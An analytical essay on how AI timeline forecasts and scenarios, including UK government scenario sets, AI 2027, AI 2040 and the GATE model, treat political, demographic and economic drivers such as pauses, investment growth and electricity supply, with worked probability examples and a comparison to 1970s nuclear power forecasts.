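| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
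|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerated | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Four of the six uncertainties are social, economic or political: who has access to the best AI, how widely people adopt it, what happens to jobs, and whether countries cooperate. But the office groups the scenarios under three technological trajectories and uses the other uncertainties to distinguish futures within each. Those uncertainties make a large difference. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but one has stable unemployment and an economic boom, while the other has recession-level unemployment and large protests against AI.

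The grouping hides why progress slows. In Slow Burn, the causes are limited compute, limited data and the weaknesses of current AI designs. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes chips scarce. Both scenarios score 1 for capability and appear under the same technological heading.

The set also ties adoption closely to capability. Both scenarios with slow progress score 3 or less for adoption, and the other three score 4 or 5. The 2023 set was more varied. Its "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored highest for capability but only 2 for use, because powerful but unreliable models put people off. In 2026 the office merged that scenario into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption. The office says it generally assumes better AI will spread further, but it concedes that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep use low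 even when capability is high. None of the five 2026 scenarios covers that possibility, which would matter greatly to a ministry planning for job losses.

The office deliberately left out any action by the British government. The scenarios with high adoption and displacement also assume that no regulation, large redistribution of income or public backlash has stopped AI from spreading, which the office notes is true of all five scenarios. Opposition can still slow that spread. In Slow Burn, populist parties' campaigns against AI deter some organisations from using it. Foreign governments do act. In Take-Off, the American government runs the leading companies in partnership with their owners, and China has nationalised its AI industry.

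Users of published scenarios can narrow the range further. Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set for its planning and treated high capability as a baseline, arguing that it needed to know how the country would deploy advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, leaving out the only scenario in which a conflict holds AI back and the only one in which adoption stays very low.

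### Politics as a reaction in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains far more politics than a typical forecast, but nearly all of it follows from advances in AI. It followed the example of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which added up the recent growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and concluded that human-level AI by 2027 was plausible. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to start a national project by 2027 or 2028, after it saw what AI could do.

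The AI Futures Project's scenario follows the same order in more detail. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to a national AI programme after officials warn about the race. In late 2026 cheap AI disrupts the job market for junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In early 2027 the leading company shows the government Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human hackers, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president considers nationalising the company but decides against it. China steals the model, the president orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. A month later the company makes its major algorithmic breakthroughs, apparently without any delay from these events.

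Two political factors affect the technology. Export controls limit China's supply of chips and keep its leading company about six months behind, and the theft of Agent-2 helps that company catch up. Both change the gap between the companies, but neither changes when the leading American company reaches its milestones. The vote on whether to slow down can change the pace, but by then AI has automated the American company's coding.

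The order reflects the AI Futures Project's judgement, stated in *About Us*, that major government intervention is unlikely before a company has built an automated research engineer. The group expects governments to consider "extreme moves" after that. It also fixed the dates early, so the politics had to fit around them. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

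Political decisions had more influence on events in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments. Most of the games ended with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but the route varied. In some, governments left power to the leading company, in some China invaded Taiwan, and in a few the conflict grew into a world war. But the exercise starts in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built, so players could not affect whether or when that milestone came.

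The judgement that politics will lag behind AI may be right, since officials will learn of each step late if AI advances quickly and mostly inside companies. But the scenario is not evidence for this, because its authors assumed it. The American export-control order of June 2026 came ten months before they expected governments to become forceful, although it was a much smaller step than nationalisation.

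### Politics as the cause in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, the next scenario from the same forecasters at AI Futures Project, makes a political decision the main driver. According to its announcement, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. In the story, the two countries make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence comes in 2040. This ten-year delay is longer than any in the previous section that the forecasters or their critics got by changing a technical input.

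The forecasters chose that delay as part of a recommendation. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to follow the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. *AI 2040* is therefore a forecast conditional on a political event. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably.

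The scenario does explain how the deal could hold. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones through customer records and the power use of data centres, and move them to sites that both sides can inspect. The scenario estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. This limits how long the deal can safely delay superintelligence. Alexander adds a political limit, since the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades but expired in 2026.

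The predicted effects are very large even with the delay. In *AI 2040* a payment to every American citizen starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These outcomes require firms to replace workers almost as soon as AI can do their jobs, and legislators to agree on a vast redistribution. Alexander calls these chapters a "pleasant fantasy" and says the scenario relies on trustworthy AI forecasters to persuade voters and politicians.

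One reader commented on the announcement that the political assumptions needed more attention. The reader thought the plan assumes that American leaders will have accepted by 2028 that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. The reader also asked why the government would not take over unpopular AI companies, since it has the legal power and candidates would compete to offer the simplest solution. That objection is hard to dismiss because *AI 2027*, by the same authors, has a president consider nationalisation.

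### The missing population

The 28 sub-uncertainties in the British 2026 set, the five main uncertainties in the 2023 set and the Centre for Future Generations' parameters all leave out population. The Government Office for Science notes that older people use AI less, but does not consider how an ageing workforce would affect adoption. The Centre for Future Generations comes closer in one sentence of its story, where ageing populations and rising healthcare costs make governments value freely downloadable AI, which is one reason they don't restrict it before hackers misuse it. The Centre does not develop this effect of demography on law.

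*AI 2040* treats population as a background assumption. According to a footnote, average wealth grows about as fast as the economy, partly because the population hardly increases. Alexander lists collapsing fertility among the dangers that AI might help solve, and so among the reasons not to delay AI too long, but notes that the point did not make it into the main text.

The Stanford simulation is the exception, since it includes people of different ages who work, save and retire. It would be well suited to testing whether an older country gains or loses more from AI. But including age groups does not by itself make ageing an important cause of the model's results.

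### The charge of technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual change are also technologically determinist, even though they give society more time to respond. Jedlička's paper examines two of them, by Kasirzadeh (2025) and by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which AI slowly weakens human control over the economy, culture and politics without a sudden takeover.

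Jedlička grants that both scenarios cover many areas of society but objects to how these areas interact. Every feedback makes matters worse. Job losses, for example, weaken institutions, and weak institutions allow more harm. Neither scenario includes much feedback in the other direction, such as unions, voters or governments reacting to the harm and reducing it. Both also assume that AI spreads fairly uniformly, although the European Union, China and the United States regulate it differently. Jedlička thinks *AI 2027*, with its rivalry between two states, may be closer to reality on this point.

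The historical evidence for the charge is mixed. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. These cases show that people resist, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. In another example, a British law of 1846 settled the standard width of railway track, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped settle it in the United States. Politics decided what form the railways took, but not whether countries built them. These cases therefore support the charge better for scenarios about social effects, like the two that Jedlička criticises, than for forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

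Kulveit and colleagues also answer the complaint that scenarios leave out resistance. They expect AI to strengthen the state's security forces enough to suppress a revolt. This is open to doubt, but it is a political argument rather than an oversight.

Policy scenarios can be defended differently, because they leave politics out so that readers can add it. The Government Office for Science wrote its 2023 scenarios "policy off" because officials cannot test a new policy against a future that already contains it. To find out whether a retraining scheme would work, for example, they need to see unemployment without it. The office stated that it was implausible for the British government to do nothing until 2030, so it clearly did not intend the scenarios as forecasts.

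This defence justifies leaving out the choices of whoever uses the scenarios, but not other countries' regulations, a worldwide recession or the ageing of the workforce, which a British minister cannot decide. A planner needs scenarios to include these for the same reason they include AI capability, because a policy has to work in spite of them. The 2026 set includes some such factors, such as a market correction in 2028 and a conflict in East Asia. But public backlash does not stop AI in any of the five scenarios, even though the Government Office for Science writes that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption.

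## When leaving out a driver makes a forecast wrong

Published scenarios leave out many non-technical drivers, but this does not always make their forecasts wrong. A model without a variable for elections can still give the right date if elections change nothing that affects that date. The error depends on how much the missing driver changes after publication and which way that change pushes the outcome.

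### What a trend line already contains

A trend line reflects everything that shaped its data, including politics and economics. Between 2019 and 2025, while AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months, investors kept funding larger training runs, few laws limited training, and Taiwan kept supplying chips. Anyone who extends the line implicitly assumes these conditions will continue, so leaving them out makes the forecast wrong only if they change. A forecaster who then lowers the forecast to account for laws that were already in force counts those laws twice.

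Past data may also reveal nothing about how strong a driver is. Suppose an index of AI ability gains 15 points a year for five years, and investment doubles every year. Write the yearly gain as

gain = a + b·x,

where x is 1 if investment doubles and 0 if it stays flat. Since x was 1 in every year, the data show only that a + b = 15. They fit a = 15 and b = 0 exactly as well as a = 5 and b = 10, or a = 0 and b = 15. All three versions give the same forecast while investment keeps doubling. If it goes flat, they predict gains of 15, 5 and 0 points. A statistician looking for an effect of investment in these five years would find none, however strong the effect was.

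In the forum essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that the real value of b is close to the maximum. On this view, AI's apparently exponential progress disappears after adjusting for investment, and a pause would frighten investors so badly that only the slow improvement of chips would remain. This may be too strong, because investment, algorithms and the number of researchers have all grown together, so adjusting for investment also removes much of the effect of the other two.

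The choice of years matters for the same reason. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5, partly because new models had followed the faster trend that began in 2024. If heavier spending caused some of the speedup, the shorter doubling time will last only as long as spending keeps growing.

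Technical drivers can be just as hard to see in old data. Before 2025 AI did little AI research, so past trends gave almost no information about how much it would speed that research up. The AI Futures Model includes this effect, but its designers had to guess how strong it would be. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

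METR's figure is uncertain. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Still, if METR is roughly right, the designers set a technical driver too low, which made their dates too late.

### No error, a narrow range or a bias

Suppose a technical model forecasts that an AI company will reach some milestone in exactly 24 months. Each month there is also a 2% chance of a six-month political pause, which can happen only once. The chance of no pause in 24 months is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, so the median stays at 24 months, while the mean rises by 0.38 × 6 ≈ 2.3 months.

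| Monthly risk of a pause | Chance of a pause | Median (months) | Mean (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7% | 24 | 24.4 |
| 2% | 38% | 24 | 26.3 |
| 3% | 52% | 30 | 27.1 |
| 5% | 71% | 30 | 28.2 |

If the chance of a pause is 0.3% a month, leaving it out of the forecast does almost no harm. At 2%, the forecast still has the right median but shows no spread, even though there is a 38% chance of a six-month delay. At 5%, the median is six months too early.

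The median jumps between a monthly risk of 2% and 3% because the technical model gives a single date. If the model instead spread the date evenly between 12 and 36 months, a 2% monthly risk would already move the median from 24 months to about 26.

An omission can also make a forecast's range too narrow without shifting its average. If a pause has a 20% chance of adding six months and an investment boom has a 20% chance of saving six, the median and the mean both remain 24 months. A forecaster who ignores both shocks will be six months too early 20% of the time and six months too late 20% of the time. These errors average out over many independent forecasts, but the bias from omitting a one-sided risk does not, because every forecaster who omits it errs in the same direction.

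Forecasts of AI are seldom independent. If ten groups leave out a six-month pause and it happens, all ten forecasts will be six months too early. These errors all come from a single event, so they don't show that the groups were biased, and the groups may have been right that a pause was unlikely. Distinguishing bias from bad luck requires forecasts about different technologies in different decades, which were affected by different shocks.

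### Whether shocks mostly cause delay

One reason to expect a bias is that shocks can delay AI by more than they can bring it forward. A government can halt large training runs and a war could cut off the supply of chips, perhaps for decades, but no shock can bring AI forward by more than the time left before it would otherwise arrive.

If a forecast puts a piece of work at 24 months but leaves out a shock that is equally likely to double or halve the pace of progress, its average date will be too early. With the shock, the work takes either 12 or 48 months, which averages 30. Leaving out the same shock makes a forecast of AI's average ability too low, because after 24 months AI will have made either twice or half the expected progress, which averages 1.25 times the expected amount.

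Some shocks speed AI up. Governments may fund it directly, an arms race may loosen safety rules, and investors may put in more money. A boom that raised the pace by half from the start would cut 24 months to 16, saving eight months, while the pause adds six. If the monthly risk of the pause is 2%, a 27% chance of such a boom would bring the mean back to 24 months.

Drivers that slow AI progress can act faster than drivers that speed it up, though. A boom that began in the twelfth month would save only four months, and new money takes time to become chips and power plants, whereas a ban on training can take effect within days. So the asymmetry argument is more convincing for a date two years away than for one ten years away.

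Recent experience does not clearly show that leaving out delays makes forecasts too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, by a little. The most relevant forecast is Todd's own March 2025 estimate of AI abilities by the end of 2026, which assumed the trend would continue and was too low. Extending a trend leaves out every new shock, so if delays had dominated, Todd's figures should have been too high. However, the test covers only what AI can do, in a period without any long halt to development.

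*AI 2027* also assumed a smooth path, but it erred in the other direction, predicting progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measurable predictions. With data up to July 2026, they raised this to about 75%. Politics probably explains little of the 65% figure, because it covers 2025, before the export-control order against Anthropic. It is more likely that the scenario's curves were too steep.

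Lifland's allowance for missing factors pushed back the date for the automated coder, but it has also moved another date earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in early 2026, Lifland's date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks is 1.5 years earlier than the model's. Lifland judges the model's date too late because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and the automation of the wider economy.

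### Why a smooth path can be the most likely one and still too fast

In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, and that its medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The gap between the most likely year and the medians follows from how delays add up, though many readers took it for an inconsistency.

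Suppose five unrelated shocks could hit AI development before a milestone that is 24 months away: a recession, a blockade of Taiwan, a strict new law, a serious accident and a scandal at the leading company. Each has a 20% chance of happening and would delay the milestone by six months. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance that only a recession happens is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, the same as for each of the other four. The path with no shocks is therefore at least four times as likely as any other path.

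Five paths contain exactly one shock. Each ends at 30 months, and together they have a 41% chance, which makes 30 months the most likely date as well as the median. The single most likely path ends six months earlier, at 24 months.

Adding a recession to the story would correct the date, but the story would then have only an 8% chance of coming true. A writer could tell the story without a shock and print the later date beside it, or include one shock and explain that it stands for any of the five.

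### The case for leaving drivers out

Non-technical drivers are hard to predict, and a bad estimate can be worse than none. In the pause example, with a true risk of 2% a month, a forecaster who ignores the pause puts the mean 2.3 months too early, while one who guesses 10% puts it 3.2 months too late. But a rough guess can still help. A forecaster who guesses 5%, two and a half times the true risk, puts the mean 1.9 months too late, which is slightly better than ignoring the pause.

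The result reverses for the median. A forecaster who guesses 5% gets a median of 30 months, while one who leaves out the pause gets the correct median of 24. Whether to include a poorly understood driver therefore depends partly on which number readers will use. A forecaster who cannot even guess the direction of a driver's effect can still widen the range.

Every event added to a story makes it less probable, but people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, although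 a break caused by an invasion cannot be more likely than a break from any cause.

Adding a political crisis can therefore make a scenario more convincing but less likely. Ten independent details with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all being right. The same applies to technical details, such as the month of an algorithmic breakthrough. Leaving out shocks also adds a detail, that nothing goes wrong, which has only a 33% chance in the example of five shocks. A delay of at least six months has a 67% chance, because many different events could cause one. Forecasters can allow for political delays in general without predicting any particular event.

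A better reason for leaving politics out, and the one behind the British "policy off" scenarios, is that the reader may be the person who decides the policy. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and used the forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause. A forecast that already allowed for a likely pause would give a later date, which would make the pause look less urgent and could make it less likely.

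Conditional forecasts are harder to check. If governments do slow AI down, nobody can tell whether the 2027 date would have been right. The condition can also be vague. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. In a simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), this wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. That slowdown is deliberate, but it may be too short to count as substantial.

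The condition has also changed. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic ruled out catastrophes and major supply disruptions as well as slowdowns by governments or companies, but the November 2026 wording mentions only deliberate slowdowns. Taken literally, the new date has to allow for a recession or an earthquake in Taiwan, while the old date did not have to allow for the earthquake.

### When readers drop the condition

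A conditional forecast is useful only to people who remember the condition, and press coverage often omits it. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner ran a story headlined *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the Guardian used almost the same headline. The Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo's team had moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and expected superintelligence in 2034. Its story describes 2027 as a "most likely" guess and notes that some of the team had expected longer. It calls the scenario one of "unchecked AI development", which hints at the condition, but it doesn't explain that the dates assume no slowdown by governments or companies.

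The omission matters because it makes something governments can change look inevitable. Six months later the same forecasters published *AI 2040*, in which an agreement between two governments delays superintelligence by ten years. A reader who knew only the newspaper's dates would have had no reason to think such a delay possible.

The Irish Examiner also blurs what the forecast was about. To explain the later dates, it quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, on the "enormous inertia in the real world" that will delay complete social change. But the dates were for what AI could do, not how soon it would change society, and they moved in large part because the AI Futures Project had lowered a technical estimate, the effect of AI on its own development.

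The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it had been confident about 2027. It also objected that several outlets had compared its old most likely year with its new model's prediction from median inputs. A most likely year tends to come before a median, so the comparison exaggerated how far the forecast had moved. By the group's figures, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI went from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group did not include the missing condition in its list of errors.

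The group's headlines can omit the condition too. The full title of the November 2026 update ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the condition appears in brackets in the text. Two days later, 新智元 announced in a headline that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year, and correctly gave the condition in the body of the article.

Three articles are too few to show how often this happens. A reader who finishes the Chinese report will know about the condition, but can't work out the overall probability of the milestone without knowing how likely a slowdown is.

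## Economic drivers: investment, electricity and demand

How long AI's past trends continue depends partly on how long investors, chipmakers and power companies can support them. The effect of money is easiest to see if we split the growth of compute into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar.

### Spending and computing per dollar

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Together, these imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three quarters of the growth and better chips for one quarter.

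Halving the growth of spending can mean halving the annual percentage increase or making spending take twice as long to double. If spending grows 250% a year, a factor of 3.5, the first lowers the annual factor to 2.25 and the second lowers it to √3.5 ≈ 1.87. The table applies each definition from the end of 2026, with chips improving as before. The cost column starts from an assumed cost of $1 billion for the largest training run today, a level that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected by 2027.

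| Spending from the end of 2026 | Spending growth per year | Compute growth per year | Compute at the end of 2030 (2026 = 1) | Cost of the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 3.5× | 5.2× | 740 | $150 billion |
| Half the percentage growth | 2.25× | 3.4× | 126 | $26 billion |
| Twice the doubling time | 1.87× | 2.8× | 60 | $12 billion |
| No growth | 1× | 1.49× | 5 | $1 billion |

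If the doubling time doubles, compute in 2030 is 12 times below trend. The largest run at the end of 2030 is then the size the trend implies for mid-2029, and compute reaches the trend's 2030 level in mid-2033. If the same slowdown started in 2029, the year from which *AI 2027* halves compute growth, compute in 2030 would be only 3.5 times below trend.

Better algorithms could make up a twelvefold shortfall in compute, but only slowly. Studies cited in *GATE* found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Making up the shortfall would take about 3.6 halvings, or 33 to 58 months of extra algorithmic progress, while researchers would also have less compute for experiments.

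Absolute numbers are less certain than these ratios. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and companies have published little about their largest models since. Even the past growth rate is uncertain. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and the gap between 2.4 and 3.5 compounds to a factor of 4.5 over four years.

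### Longer runs, a larger share and longer waits

A company can raise its training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks this source of growth may end around 2027. Without that contribution, fivefold growth would slow to roughly threefold unless companies added chips faster.

The leading companies can also take chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world's total, they reach about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 39-fold over four years. That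 is less than the 60 in the table, so running out of other users' chips would slow the leading companies at least as much as halving the growth of their spending. They could delay this slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to training.

In the same analysis, Josh You calculates that keeping up fourfold growth beyond that point would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues from the funding side that spending can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

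Long lead times also limit how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, compares how long investments of different sizes take to produce usable compute. Renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment requires new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase adds about a year. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money therefore wait longer at each step, which delays a trillion-dollar computing cluster from 2030 to around 2035.

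The slope of that relationship is a rough estimate, and the article says it could be half as steep. Some companies have also moved much faster. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. When the article was published, it estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the factor at 3, so the slowdown had not yet begun, although most of the forecast concerns later years.

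### Investment as a result in *GATE*

Most forecasters choose a path for spending themselves. One Epoch AI projection of how many large models companies will train, for example, uses a conservative and an aggressive path for investment in the largest training run. *GATE* calculates investment instead. An imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner maximizes the value of people's consumption over time, so it gives up some consumption now if AI will increase later consumption enough to make up for it.

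Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, and larger training runs let AI do more of the tasks in the economy. The share of tasks AI can do stays constant until training compute passes a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase. If AI can do 10% of tasks at 10²⁸ FLOP and all of them at 10³² FLOP, it can do 55% at 10³⁰ FLOP, halfway on the logarithmic scale. The planner uses the compute left over from training to run AI on those tasks as "digital workers", which raises output, and reinvests part of that output in more compute.

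*GATE* also makes haste expensive. Let x be the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, scaled by a constant that stands for how slowly supply adjusts. Each unit then costs

((1 + x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·x)

times its normal price, where the modellers consider values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and the constant set to one year, adding as much compute as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding three times as much costs 7 times. Shortages of chips and factories enter the model through this formula.

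With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes about 20% of world output to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the model's optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so even a huge investment is worthwhile if it lets AI do all their work sooner. Actual AI capital spending was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

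Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap between modelled and actual investment by making the model's investors more realistic. Letting companies capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed modelled investment in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual investment. They take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. There is good reason to take the second explanation seriously, because *GATE* makes faster investment more expensive but has no fixed waiting times, so its planner can buy what real investors would have to wait four years for.

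The uncertainty setting in *GATE* is also lopsided. The planner begins unsure whether AI will stall at 30% of tasks, but in every run AI can automate all tasks. Investors can therefore discover that they were too cautious, but they can never invest heavily and then find that AI has stalled.

The modellers list other omissions: electricity supply, the capacity of chip factories, training data, competition between companies, prices and interest rates, and laws that keep AI out of occupations such as judging. *GATE* is therefore better for studying how far expected gains could raise investment than for studying what could reduce it. Projections set by hand have one advantage, which is that they start from real budgets.

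*GATE*, like *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, effectively rules out AI rapidly improving its own software without many more chips, so it may overstate how much a late investment slump would delay advanced AI.

### Power, neighbours and company finances in 2026

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that to double by 2030. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published earlier in 2026, forecast 950 terawatt-hours, and the IEA's World Energy Outlook in November forecast about 1,000. These forecasts of electricity use are weak evidence of how capable AI will be, because chips do more computing per watt each year and many data centres do other work.

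The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows how supply holds back construction. Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, largely data centres, than the world invests in oil and gas production. Yet the agency's outlook for 2030 is still close to the one it published in 2025, because builders have to wait for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines, memory chips and chip packaging. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms as well as data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Some American developers avoid the queue by burning gas on site, but this shifts the shortage to turbines. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders of gas turbines for data centres rose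 70% in 2025.

The price of electricity matters far less than the wait to get it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that energy made up 2 to 6% of the cost of training. If the price of electricity doubled, a company with a fixed budget would lose less than two weeks of compute growth at the current trend.

Local opposition also delays growth in capacity, and its effect depends on how widely it spreads. If residents blocked one project in five and the developers found no other sites, new capacity would fall by a fifth. Since new capacity doubles every nine months, the industry would make up the loss in about three months. If objections added a year to every project, capacity would run a year behind for as long as they lasted. Developers can usually move to another town, so opposition is likely to affect total capacity mainly where it changes state or national rules.

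Company finances could change faster than the electricity grid. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge.

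The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would spend the whole sum in about two and a half years. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, a pace that would multiply it 4.7 times in a year, but growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before. If sales stalled, Anthropic would have to renegotiate the commitments or raise money from investors who knew about the stall.

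So far there is no clear sign that any of this has slowed the largest training runs. Spending is still growing threefold a year at one of the two leading companies and fourfold at the other, and the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Tight supply has instead raised the cost of renting AI chips, by about 30% in early 2026. The richest companies can pay that, so shortages probably hit smaller developers first. However, this evidence is about spending and data centres, and outsiders cannot see the training runs themselves well enough to rule out a modest slowdown.

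### Nuclear power, 1972 to 2000

Nuclear power is an example of a working technology that met weak demand and rising costs. Forecasters in the early 1970s predicted how much nuclear capacity utilities would build. The table compares their forecasts for 2000 with the actual capacity, in gigawatts. The 1972 forecast comes from Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, and the later ones from Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. The American outcome comes from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and the worldwide outcome from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

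| Forecast for 2000 | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1972: United States | 825–1,500 | 98 | 8–15 |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1974: United States | 850–1,400 | 98 | 9–14 |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1974: world | 2,450–3,950 | 351 | 7–11 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1974: world, most likely | 3,600 | 351 | 10 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1974: world, maximum | 5,300 | 351 | 15 |

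Even the low ends of the forecasts were at least seven times too high. The forecasters relied on a strong cost argument. After oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most a quarter as much as oil for the same electricity. The savings would repay a reactor's higher construction cost within three to four years.

The forecasters listed political constraints, including licensing, public attitudes and government commitment, and wrote that several of these "cannot at present be quantified". Their maximum case removed every constraint specific to nuclear power and projected 5,300 gigawatts, while their most likely case kept the constraints and projected 3,600, about a third less. Actual capacity was 93% below the maximum case, partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast.

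American forecasts of nuclear capacity for 1980 rose from 40 gigawatts in those made in 1962 to 151 in 1971. The drop to 102 by 1974 was a warning, since it came while the oil crisis was making nuclear power look cheaper.

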